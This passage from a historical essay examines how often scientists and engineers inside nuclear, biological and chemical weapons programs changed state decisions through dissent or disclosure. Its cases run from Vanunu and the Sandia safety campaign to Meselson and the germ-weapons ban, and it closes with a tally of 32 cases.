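How easily a program could continue without the scientists who objected depended on more than their talent. Kapitsa was one of the Soviet Union's best physicists, but Stalin could make up for losing his advice by spending more. Joliot-Curie was the most important nuclear scientist in France, but he left after doing the part that others would have found hardest. Rotblat was one of thousands of people at Los Alamos, and the work was only months from completion.

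Assassinations did not stop Iraq's program, even though Iraq had far fewer senior scientists and should have been easier to disrupt. The Arms Control Association writes that three scientists working on Osirak were killed, presumably by Israel, and finds that their deaths had no material effect. One more scientist's refusal was therefore unlikely to end the program.

Reluctance shared by many scientists may achieve more than individual dissent. Few senior physicists worked on the American hydrogen bomb in the late 1940s, but the project also had no workable design. It is hard to tell whether the lack of physicists held back the design or the lack of a design kept physicists away. Their reluctance did not last once Teller and Ulam had found a design.

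None of the four refusals came while the state was still trying to recruit the scientist. Groves, by contrast, was still recruiting when he gave up his plan to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. Each of the four also acted alone, and the authorities kept three of the refusals from becoming anything larger by silencing Rotblat, isolating Kapitsa and imprisoning al-Shahristani.

### Telling outsiders

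Even a scientist who is easy to replace can disclose a secret. Mordechai Vanunu was a technician who had worked since 1977 in the plutonium unit of Israel's reactor at Dimona. Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair* recounts that he was laid off in 1985 and took 57 photographs inside the plant before leaving the country. On October 5, 1986, the London *Sunday Times* used his information to report that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most earlier estimates.

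Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him there before the story appeared, according to the Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004). Trial records summarized by JTA show that Prime Minister Shimon Peres had ordered his arrest abroad. Vanunu told the closed court that he had wanted to force the government to put the program under closer scrutiny. According to J. Weekly, Peres testified that the disclosure had spurred hostile countries to try to "even the balance". Peres had an obvious interest in saying so, and Iraq, at least, had started its secret program years before the disclosure.

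The court sentenced Vanunu to 18 years for espionage and treason. JTA's *Vanunu Sentenced to 18 Years for Treason, Espionage* noted that people considered this lenient, since each count could carry a life term. He served all of it, much of it in solitary confinement. Index on Censorship's *A victim of Israel's atomic bluff* (2007) reported that Israel had jailed him again for talking to foreigners, which the terms of his release forbade. No inspections followed his disclosure, and decades later Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle-Blower* put the arsenal at 80 weapons or more. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so other governments could not accuse it of breaching the treaty. The United States, its main ally, did not want to press the matter.

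Vladimir Pasechnik's information reached governments that did want to use it. He directed a Leningrad institute belonging to Biopreparat, an officially civilian organization that secretly developed biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but the convention had no inspection system. In October 1989 Pasechnik defected to Britain during a trip to France and described a program much larger than Western intelligence had believed, including work on plague. He went privately to a foreign government without first objecting to his own, so his case only marginally counts as dissent from inside.

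The British and American governments protested privately to Moscow in May 1990 because they were reluctant to embarrass Mikhail Gorbachev while negotiating with him over Germany and arms control. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything and kept them away from some equipment. Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned the program in April 1992, and that September the three countries agreed on further visits. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

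Pasechnik deserves much of the credit for the first visits, because the protest relied on what he had said. The ban is harder to attribute to him, because the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime and Yeltsin had reasons to abandon Soviet secrecy and to please the West.

Vil Mirzayanov's job at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, in Moscow, was to keep foreign spies from detecting its work. He learned that the institute was still developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while the government was negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. On September 16, 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, described the work in the newspaper *Moscow News*. Mirzayanov left out the chemical formulas. The security service arrested him five weeks later for revealing state secrets, and a secret trial began in January 1994. Prosecutors dropped the case that March,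 after protests from scientists and governments abroad.

When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, its lists of controlled chemicals did not name the Novichok agents. Mirzayanov published formulas in a memoir in 2008, but the lists stayed the same. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The poisoning prompted the treaty's members to add these agents to the lists the following year, although Mirzayanov's warning had helped outsiders recognize the agent.

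| | Disclosure | First response | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu | October 1986 | Abduction before publication, then 18 years in prison | No inspections or treaty change |
| Pasechnik | October 1989 | Private protest after 7 months, first site visits after 15 | Russian ban after two and a half years |
| Mirzayanov | September 1992 | Arrest after 5 weeks, charges dropped after 18 months | Agents added to the treaty lists after 27 years |

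All three men revealed real secret programs, so the quality of their information does not explain the different results. In Pasechnik's case, Britain and the United States could point to a treaty that the Soviet Union had broken, and they needed to know what its laboratories could do. It also helped that he was safe in Britain. Vanunu and Mirzayanov were within reach of the states they had exposed, which prosecuted them.

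### Should a scientist stay or leave?

Rotblat had agreed to work on the bomb for one purpose, and he left because that purpose was gone, not to delay the bomb. He thought he should stop even if others carried on. Al-Shahristani told Fisk, "I never regretted the stand I took." On this view, people are responsible for what they help to make, even if someone else would have made it without them.

The argument for staying also assumes that a scientist who leaves can be replaced. If the program will continue anyway, leaving mainly changes who is present when officials make decisions, and the replacement may have fewer doubts. Sakharov was able to halve the yield of the largest bomb in history because he was in charge of designing it. After 1963 he remained in the program partly in case he was needed in a future crisis.

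Kozhevnikov's example of Sergei Vavilov, who headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences from 1945 to 1951, is harder to judge. In September 1946 Vavilov wrote the report that led the Academy to dismiss Kapitsa from his institute. A year later he quietly asked the director of another institute to hire Kapitsa. Before a planned meeting in 1949 to denounce disloyal ideas in physics, Vavilov drafted a speech that blamed no Soviet physicist by name, then gave in when colleagues demanded something harsher. He also carried out the government's measures against geneticists. Kozhevnikov suggests that a more principled person in that post might have done Soviet science more harm.

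Someone who favors refusal could answer that Vavilov was doing part of the harm he was there to limit. The case for staying is also weaker when scientists are easy to replace, because officials then have little reason to listen to them. Rotblat had no official role in deciding how to use the bomb. If he had stayed at Los Alamos, he would have worked on it for several more months and perhaps signed a petition that Truman never saw.

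But refusal is weaker when the state can hide it. Rotblat's colleagues could not learn from his example in 1944, whereas Franck and Szilard, who stayed, at least put an argument on record. Rotblat's position also depended partly on results. He had joined because he thought a bomb would deter Hitler, and he admitted forty years later that he could not promise to act differently in a similar situation.

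The case for staying is therefore strongest for someone like Sakharov, who could influence particular decisions, and weak for a junior scientist who only hopes for a chance to object. Rotblat took part only because of the threat of a German bomb, and he left when that threat no longer held. Colleagues who had started on the same condition put off their objections until after the test, and then until after the war, when the bombs had fallen on two cities.

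## When did technical objections from inside change a decision?

Some insiders made technical objections, whereas most of the dissenters so far objected to what a weapon would do to people. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories warned that bombs already in service might go off in a fire or a crash, and a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory argued that the United States could stop testing its warheads. The engineers and the physicist eventually got much of what they wanted, although the engineers waited more than fifteen years. Another Livermore physicist tried to correct exaggerated claims about a laser weapon and achieved almost nothing. The biologist Matthew Meselson helped end the American biological weapons program, which had few strong defenders.

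### Bombs that might go off by accident

Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the circuits that arm them. During the Cold War the Air Force kept loaded bombers on quick reaction alert, ready to take off within minutes, and bombers sometimes burned or crashed. In 1961 one broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single switch kept one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding at full power. When bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosives inside some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

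In March 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, required that the chance of a faulty weapon exploding by accident be no higher than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in each accident (reprinted in House Armed Services Committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, 1990). Sandia's engineers then burned and crushed weapon parts and found that they could not predict what the older circuits would do. A charred circuit board can start to conduct electricity, and melted solder can reconnect a broken circuit.

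By 1972 Sandia's engineers had a design that failed predictably. It puts the critical parts of the firing system in a sealed-off region behind two switches called strong links. One closes only when the crew enters a code, and the other only when it detects the motion of a real flight. The same region contains a weak link, which the bomb needs in order to arm. The weak link breaks when it gets too hot, so a fire should disable the bomb before the strong links fail. Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended a less sensitive explosive that would probably survive a crash without detonating. A bomb needed a greater weight of this explosive because it held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound.

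Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He could require these features in new designs, and the first bomb with the new switches entered service in 1977, but he needed other people's consent to change older weapons. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how he tried to get their consent. William Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department and sided with Peurifoy, so his history is a participant's account, but official reviews confirm its main points.

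On February 1, 1974, Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal to refit the older bombs. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, led the successful opposition. They argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, then went to General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's weapons work, and got no response. On November 15 Fowler put their concerns in a letter with the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile", which Sandia later reprinted in its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. According to Stevens, Fowler asked the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four others. Until then, Fowler wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the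 risk and these weapons to be on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

Officials responded with studies. Graves and Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, visited Sandia and saw a display of burned weapon parts, and Stevens reports that both reacted angrily. A joint study in 1975 and 1976 rated the whole stockpile, and a program to improve it followed, but the 1981 budget left out the money Sandia had requested. Sandia's engineers kept showing the burned parts to visitors and had briefed about 5,000 people by 1990. A presidential task group reported in 1985 that engineers had known in 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, and found it "distressing that it took until 1984 to begin modifying weapons."

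The opponents had some technical arguments too. Harold Smith, a consultant to the Air Force, thought that fire would cause so many short circuits that a burning bomb would go dead. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve". The physicist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the weapons' nuclear safety record "perfect", since no accident in 45 years had caused a nuclear explosion. Sandia could not prove that an accident would cause one. It could only say that nobody knew how the older circuits would behave, which was hard to turn into an urgent request.

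### How the missiles came off the bombers

By 1988 the argument had narrowed to one weapon, a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, which bombers carried on alert. The main fear was that a fire aboard a bomber would detonate the missiles' explosives, spreading plutonium. Peurifoy invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing that February and got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, wrote to the Energy Department in early 1989. He had softened the letter and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had suggested, and he also got no reply.

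Senator John Glenn visited Sandia on April 26, 1989, and Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn asked whether the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and offered to raise it when he saw Watkins soon afterward. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had led a critical safety review the year before, was soon preparing to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy's superiors at first refused to pay for the trip.

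Watkins insisted that a safety report to President George H. W. Bush include the laboratories' concerns, and Bush learned of the problem in January 1990, according to a *Washington Post* story carried by the Roanoke Times (1990). On May 23 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the SRAM-A missiles should come off alert. The Air Force replied that the missile was "a safe weapon system". Peurifoy was an important source for the *Post*'s coverage. On June 8 Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers until safety studies were complete, Stars and Stripes (1990) reported the next day.

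In July a joint study confirmed that the SRAM-A was not safe enough. The Pentagon's Robert Barker had insisted that the study include probability calculations, which Sandia considered impossible for such unpredictable hardware, but the results still supported Sandia. Cheney made his order permanent in December. That month three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, reported to the House Armed Services Committee that serious problems "known for at least a decade remained unattended for so many years". They recommended that in future disputes the burden should be to prove that a weapon is safe.

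Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) summarizes a tribute to Peurifoy that gives the campaign's length as twelve years. The campaign took fifteen years and seven months if counted from Fowler's letter to Cheney's order.

Stevens attributes the decision to persistence, knowledge of how the system worked, luck and "a leak to the media". He calls it "nonsensical" to think that the three laboratory directors settled the matter. One of them, Narath, had opposed the refit in 1974 and was now Sandia's president. Stevens is probably right that the directors did not start the process, because Watkins and Bush already knew about the problem. But the directors' testimony very likely affected the timing, since the Pentagon still had the missiles on alert when they testified and Cheney acted sixteen days later.

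The end of the Cold War also made the decision easier. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012) describes crews taxiing their bombers away from the alert areas on September 28, 1991, when the whole force stood down. The engineers therefore got the SRAM-A off alert less than sixteen months before it would have come off anyway. They could not have known this, since officials in 1989 expected to need until at least 1998 to replace all the missiles. The campaign reversed a decision, but the decision mattered less by then than it had in 1974.

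The engineers probably achieved more with the new weapons, for which Peurifoy did not have to persuade the Pentagon first. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded in the 1990s that most of the Drell panel's concerns had gone away, largely because the government had retired the older weapons. The council's new safety committee, which Moe's review had recommended, lasted about five years before officials merged it into another.

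Stevens believes the affair had "considerable personal costs". Moe left his firm, apparently because he had annoyed its military clients, and returned a few years later. Peurifoy got a poor performance rating in 1989 but stayed until he retired in 1991.

### Correcting the claims about the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff ran the weapons programs at Livermore, including work on an X-ray laser for President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense. The laser would have used a nuclear explosion in space to send X-rays into thin rods that would turn the X-rays into beams aimed at Soviet missiles before the blast destroyed the device. In December 1983 Edward Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to another official that a single device the size of an executive desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

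Woodruff thought both letters badly overstated the results. He drafted corrections and asked the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, to let him send them. Woodruff told the Los Angeles Times that Batzel refused and "was fully aware" that Teller's information was wrong (*Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, 1987). Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985, and the laboratory moved him to a lesser job, in an office he called "Gorky West" after the city where Sakharov was living in exile.

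Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had examined the laser before Woodruff's complaint became public. GAO (1986) found a research program "with many unresolved issues" and noted that Livermore scientists doubted the accuracy of some of the test data. These findings were much closer to Woodruff's view than to Teller's.

When Woodruff's charges reached the newspapers in October 1987, Representative George Brown asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to check them. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) confirmed that Woodruff had written letters of correction and withheld them at the director's request. But it found that other Livermore managers, and Woodruff himself, had made statements similar to most of those he now called misleading. Representative Fortney Stark called the review "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction. The GAO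 refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

The finding hurt Woodruff's credibility, but it doesn't refute his main complaint. An official can speak hopefully about a project and still object when someone tells the White House that it is nearly finished. Woodruff was also at a disadvantage because he needed Batzel's permission to write to the White House, while Teller was famous and could write whenever he liked.

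Energy Secretary John Herrington responded by warning weapons scientists not to argue in public. He said he favored free expression inside the laboratory, but that Woodruff's criticism had damaged both Livermore and the project, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff had first raised his objections inside the laboratory.

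The X-ray laser never became a weapon, but Woodruff's protest had no traceable effect on the program. The laser had serious technical problems, and its main experiments required nuclear explosions, so it could not have survived the halt in testing that began in 1992.

### Could the country stop testing?

For decades, the laboratories' strongest argument against a complete test ban was that plutonium, explosives and adhesives change as weapons age, so only a nuclear test could prove that an old or rebuilt warhead still worked. Most people who could judge this claim worked for the laboratories.

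In March 1987 Senator Edward Kennedy and five members of the House, including Les Aspin, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Batzel asking for an assessment by Kidder, a longtime weapons physicist at Livermore. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (Kidder, 1987) reviewed the results of earlier tests and the problems that had affected 14 weapon designs since 1958, which opponents of a test ban often cited as proof that testing was necessary. Kidder concluded that these problems had little bearing on the weapons then in service, which were reliable and could tolerate small variations. If a part wore out, the government could rebuild the warhead to its original specifications and trust the copy without a test explosion.

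Livermore's managers issued their own report to Congress the same month. In it, a group led by George Miller, the associate director for defense systems, defended the need for tests. Members of Congress now had two conflicting reports from the same laboratory, so they could no longer assume that the experts agreed.

After the Drell panel's report, supporters of testing argued that the country needed tests to make its weapons safer. Kidder took this argument seriously and estimated in July 1991 that bringing the remaining weapons up to modern safety standards would take 10 to 20 tests. He thereby conceded that safety improvements required some testing, but a program of that size could not justify testing indefinitely.

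In 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests, mostly for safety, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. The limit of 15 falls in the middle of Kidder's range, which fits the view that he influenced the law but doesn't prove it. President Bush opposed the restriction but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted, which included money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas.

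By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia had stopped testing, and the United States had no new warheads in development that needed testing. Congress might well have restricted testing even without Kidder, but he made it harder for opponents to call the restrictions reckless.

President Bill Clinton extended the pause and in 1995 had to decide what kind of treaty to seek. The Pentagon wanted one that allowed small nuclear tests. The government asked JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances who advise it on technical questions, whether such tests were worthwhile. Drell chaired the study, and its members included Peurifoy, now retired, and weapons designers from Los Alamos and Livermore. They reported that the country could have high confidence in its existing weapons, and that tests too small to set off boosting, the small amount of fusion that increases a fission bomb's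 yield, would add little.

On August 11, 1995, about a week after JASON's conclusions became public, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear tests of any size. He said the Energy Secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without testing. Their support depended on a large new program of computing and experiments. Kidder's simpler method, rebuilding warheads to the old specifications, would have needed much less computing and experimentation.

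JASON's advice seems to have influenced Clinton's decision more directly than Kidder's report did, because it addressed the exact question he faced. But JASON was answering an official request, and some of the laboratories' designers had signed its study. Kidder had contradicted his employer eight years earlier, when the government maintained that it needed to test. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

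Later evidence supports Kidder. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, JASON found in 2009 that the government could extend the lives of its warheads by decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". Peurifoy worried more about unnecessary changes, which might introduce new faults.

### Giving up germ weapons

The Army's working biological arsenal in the 1960s included the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three agents meant to make people too ill to fight, and two fungi that destroy crops, according to the National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*.

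Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the program in 1963 as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. When he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory, an officer told him that biological weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to develop them, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and it would be foolish to show poorer countries an inexpensive way to kill as many people as nuclear weapons could.

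Meselson spent the next six years making this case to officials and scientists. He was only partly an insider, since he had a clearance and government contacts but kept his job at Harvard and could speak publicly. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. People have emphasized their friendship. In a letter evidently to Kissinger, Meselson (1969) regretted that the *New York Times* had called them close friends and neighbors, and wrote, "I don't even know where you lived in Cambridge."

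Nixon's government ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons on May 28, 1969. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision* lists a paper that Meselson circulated privately that September on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of both kinds of weapons in war. The minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) show that Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs on October 30. The options paper that followed, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), stated that policymakers must treat chemical and biological weapons separately, which made it possible to give up one and keep the other.

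On November 25 Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the stocks and limited research to defense. Meselson later told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had "little hesitation" once the matter reached him.

Accounts differ on how much the military resisted. Meselson recalled that it had never liked these weapons, which can be slow and hard to control. Time's *Defense* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument" that the country had to match the Soviet Union. Both are partly right, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was willing to give it up.

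Nixon also had political reasons. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. The biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker argues that Nixon probably also wanted to persuade other countries that germ weapons were not worth having. This message was misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. Moscow was not persuaded and secretly built up Biopreparat, its own germ weapons program.

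The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Meselson's influence was one of them, but nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened without him.

Meselson's influence is easier to see in the later decision on toxins. Nixon's announcement did not settle whether the ban covered these poisons, such as botulinum, that living things produce. Toxins are not alive and do not spread from person to person, so the Army could argue that they were chemicals. On January 20, Meselson (1970) advised Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* that the country would "lose nothing of important value" by treating them as biological weapons. On February 14, Nixon renounced toxins too.

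Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says Nixon did this "because of one man". The timing fits, and Nixon chose what Meselson had recommended. But Meselson's covering letter said the paper was meant to help "the current discussions", so officials were already debating the question. His influence is probable, but proving it would require a record of someone in the White House relying on his paper.

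### Better arguments or easier decisions?

The engineers at Sandia had essentially the same safety argument in 1974 as in 1990, so its technical quality can't explain why it succeeded only the second time. By 1990 the missile was old, the Soviet threat was fading, and a senator and a newspaper had become interested. A government might still listen more readily to an engineer who says a bomb is unsafe than to a chemist who says that using it would be wrong.

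Livermore provides a closer comparison, because in 1987 Woodruff and Kidder were both contradicting their managers there on technical questions, under the same director, Batzel. Members of Congress had asked for Kidder's assessment in writing, so Batzel could not easily keep it inside the laboratory. Nobody in Washington had asked for Woodruff's corrections before Batzel stopped them. Kidder's position also suited the many members of Congress who already wanted to limit testing, while Woodruff was undermining a program that the President had personally promoted.

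Technical arguments had failed before. The advisers who unsuccessfully opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 doubted its design and military value as well as its morality. In 1962, Sakharov told Khrushchev that a planned test was a pointless duplicate, but the test went ahead the next day.

| Objection | Time until the decision | What the government could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia engineers: older weapons were unsafe on alert | 15 years and 7 months | Its bombers, and its other weapons on alert |
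| Woodruff: Teller had exaggerated the X-ray laser | No change | The program and its political support |
| Kidder: warheads could stay reliable without tests | 5 years to the testing law, nearly 8 to Clinton's choice | Its nuclear weapons and laboratories |
| Meselson: germ weapons were unnecessary and dangerous to develop | About 6 years | Its nuclear and chemical weapons |

In all three successes, the government gave up something it could do without. Moral objectors had mostly asked for larger concessions. Szilard wanted Truman to hold back the bomb during a war, and most of the 1949 advisers wanted the country to renounce a weapon that its rival might build. Moral requests sometimes worked when they required little sacrifice. Stimson got Kyoto off the target list in 1945 without a technical argument, and the Air Force bombed other cities instead.

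Meselson's case also shows how hard it is to separate technical arguments from moral ones. His reasoning was strategic, but he told Kissinger that he wanted mankind to close the door "against the use of disease as a weapon of war". Sakharov likewise had a moral purpose in calculating the number of fallout victims. His government accepted a partial test ban in 1963, when doing so had become easy.

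The difficulty of the decision therefore seems to explain the outcome better than the type of argument does. Still, technical claims have an advantage because people outside the dispute can check them. The Drell panel could examine the evidence on the SRAM-A, and JASON could calculate what a small test would reveal. Officials could then change course on the advice of experts they had chosen, without admitting that the weapons were wrong. But officials who did not want to act could ask for another study, as the Pentagon did for years after Fowler's letter.

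## How often has dissent from inside worked?

Good evidence shows that dissent from inside changed a state decision in two of the 32 cases below: the 1946 law on atomic energy and the removal of unsafe missiles from American bombers in 1990. Dissent may have changed something in another twelve cases. These figures are a poor guide to a future dissenter's chances because they cover only known cases, and both successes and failures can stay hidden.

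### Which cases count

A case counts if a scientist or engineer with authorized access to a secret weapons program objected to an identifiable state decision about building, testing, deploying, using or controlling its weapons. The decision could still be pending, as it was when the General Advisory Committee opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Advisers who answered an official question count if they opposed what a powerful part of the government wanted. People who disclosed what they had learned inside a program count even if they had since left it. Repeated attempts by the same people to change one decision count as one case, so Szilard's visit to Byrnes and his petition are counted together.

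This rule excludes some well-known people. When Joliot-Curie refused to build weapons, France had not yet decided to make any, and al-Shahristani was a prisoner when Saddam's half brother asked for his help. Bard was an official, not a scientist. The Los Alamos staff who petitioned for Oppenheimer in 1954 objected to a decision about a person. Including Joliot-Curie and al-Shahristani would add two failures.

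### Three more cases

The physicist Patrick Blackett opposed a British atomic bomb while he sat on the government's Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy. *Blackett Patrick Maynard Stuart* (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024) lists his committee papers from August 1945 to April 1949. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament that the committee showed his government's wish to give scientists' views "due weight" (Hansard, 1945).

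Blackett also had personal access to Attlee, but his dissent had no traceable effect. In November 1946 he sent Attlee a note on what to do if the United Nations talks on atomic energy broke down, and he described one of their meetings as friendly. The Royal Society's *Correspondence with Clement Attlee* shows that he asked for another meeting in December and that they were due to meet on February 15, 1947. But a specially convened group of ministers had already approved the bomb on January 8, at its only meeting. According to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022), it was no coincidence that the ministers responsible for spending were absent. Blackett published his objections in a book in 1948, and Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

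In 1954, staff of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) petitioned against a French bomb, but the government moved toward one that same year. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956* reports that the government created a commission on military uses of atomic energy in October and a committee on nuclear explosives in November. CEA (2025), the CEA's own history, dates the start of the decision to arm to 1954, under Premier Pierre Mendès France. The petition had no traceable effect, but confidence in this conclusion is low because it is unclear how many signers had access to military work or whether any minister considered their request.

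The third case concerns JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances who later advised President Clinton's government on small nuclear tests. In 1966 four of its members studied whether tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons would help the United States in Vietnam. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, recalled that they had heard a senior officer at a party suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy uncertain, and that they could not tell whether he was joking.

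In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) deliberately avoided moral and political judgments. They found that nuclear explosions could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but that the enemy could reopen most of the roads in about a month, and "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the existing bombing of North Vietnam's supply lines would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. American troops, concentrated in 14 bases, were much better targets. If the Soviet Union gave the other side about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, a coordinated attack could essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam.

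The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it is doubtful that the JASON study was the reason. Seymour Deitchman, a defense analyst who worked with JASON during the summer of the study, heard no more talk of using them after he returned to the Pentagon that fall, and in *An Insider's Account* he inferred that the study had "the desired effect". But he could not remember anyone discussing the nuclear part with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, and Freeman Dyson, who co-wrote the study, remembered no official reaction at all. Peter Hayes, who interviewed Deitchman, pointed out that the idea came back in February 1968, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options to relieve the besieged base at Khe Sanh. Dyson and his colleagues had also written that military experts already widely agreed that nuclear weapons would not be worth the political damage.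 The study therefore counts as having had no traceable effect, though confidence in that judgment is low.

### The count

Confidence is high if the evidence largely settles the outcome, medium if the listed outcome is more likely than not, and low if another reading is about as plausible.

| Date | Who, and what they wanted | Route | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Bohr: openness between countries | Meetings with Roosevelt and Churchill | No traceable effect | High |
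| 1944 | Bush and Conant: international inspection | Memorandum to Stimson | No traceable effect | Medium |
| 1944 | Rotblat: no bomb once Germany had given up | Left the project | No traceable effect | High |
| 1945 | Brewster: no atomic bomb | Letter to Truman | No traceable effect | Medium |
| 1945 | Franck committee: a demonstration first | Official channel | No traceable effect | High |
| 1945 | Scientific Panel: tell the Soviet Union before using the bomb | Official committee | Altered execution | Low |
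| 1945 | Szilard and co-signers: published surrender terms first | Petition | No traceable effect | High |
| 1945 | Kapitsa: one route to the bomb, more power for scientists | Letters to Stalin | No traceable effect | High |
| 1945–46 | Manhattan Project scientists: civilian control | Congress and the press | Reversed decision | High |
| 1945–47 | Blackett: no British bomb | Official committee, meetings with Attlee | No traceable effect | High |
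| 1949 | General Advisory Committee: no urgent hydrogen bomb program | Official committee | No traceable effect | High |
| By 1950 | Bethe: no hydrogen bomb | Refused the work | No traceable effect | High |
| 1952 | Oppenheimer and Bush's panel: no full-scale hydrogen bomb test | Official committee | No traceable effect | High |
| 1953 | Gavrilov: protect people from fallout | Official channel | Altered execution | Medium |
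| 1954 | Kurchatov and colleagues: a ban on nuclear weapons | Draft article sent to leaders | Later influence | Low |
| 1954 | French atomic staff: no French bomb | Petition | No traceable effect | Low |
| 1958 | Sakharov: calculation in place of tests | Through Kurchatov | No traceable effect | High |
| 1961 | Sakharov: no return to testing | Note to Khrushchev | No traceable effect | High |
| 1961 | Sakharov: less fallout from the largest bomb | His own design work | Altered execution | Medium |
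| 1962 | Sakharov: no duplicate test | Call to Khrushchev | No traceable effect | High |
| By 1963 | Sakharov and colleagues: a ban on all but underground tests | Official channel | Reversed decision | Low |
| 1963–69 | Meselson: give up germ weapons | Officials and fellow scientists | Reversed decision | Low |
| 1966 | JASON: no nuclear weapons in Vietnam | Secret study | No traceable effect | Low |
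| 1967 | Sakharov: limits on missile defense | Secret letter | No traceable effect | Medium |
| 1970 | Meselson: give up toxins too | Paper for Kissinger | Reversed decision | Medium |
| 1974–90 | Sandia engineers: unsafe weapons off alert | Official channel, then Congress and the press | Reversed decision | High |
| 1983–87 | Woodruff: correct the claims about the X-ray laser | Official channel, then Congress and the press | No traceable effect | High |
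| 1986 | Vanunu: closer scrutiny of Israel's program | Newspaper | No traceable effect | Medium |
| 1987 | Kidder: no need for further testing | Report to Congress | Reversed decision | Medium |
| 1989 | Pasechnik: expose the Soviet germ weapons program | Defection | Reversed decision | Low |
| 1992 | Mirzayanov: expose new nerve agents | Newspaper | Later influence | Low |
| 1995 | JASON: no need for small nuclear tests | Official study | Reversed decision | Medium |

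The number of successes depends on how much doubt a reader will accept.

| Reading | What counts as a success | Successes | Share of the 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Any change, with high confidence | 2 | 6% |
| Middle | Any change, with high or medium confidence | 7 | 22% |
| Loose | Any change, however uncertain, plus JASON's 1966 study | 14 | 44% |

Five cases count as successes under the middle reading but not the strict one. Kidder, Meselson on toxins, and JASON in 1995 recommended what the government then did, but no known record shows an official giving their argument as the decisive reason. Officials may have welcomed Gavrilov's warning about fallout, and if so, it was barely an objection. Sakharov controlled the design of the 50-megaton bomb, and it is unclear whether anyone opposed his smaller version.

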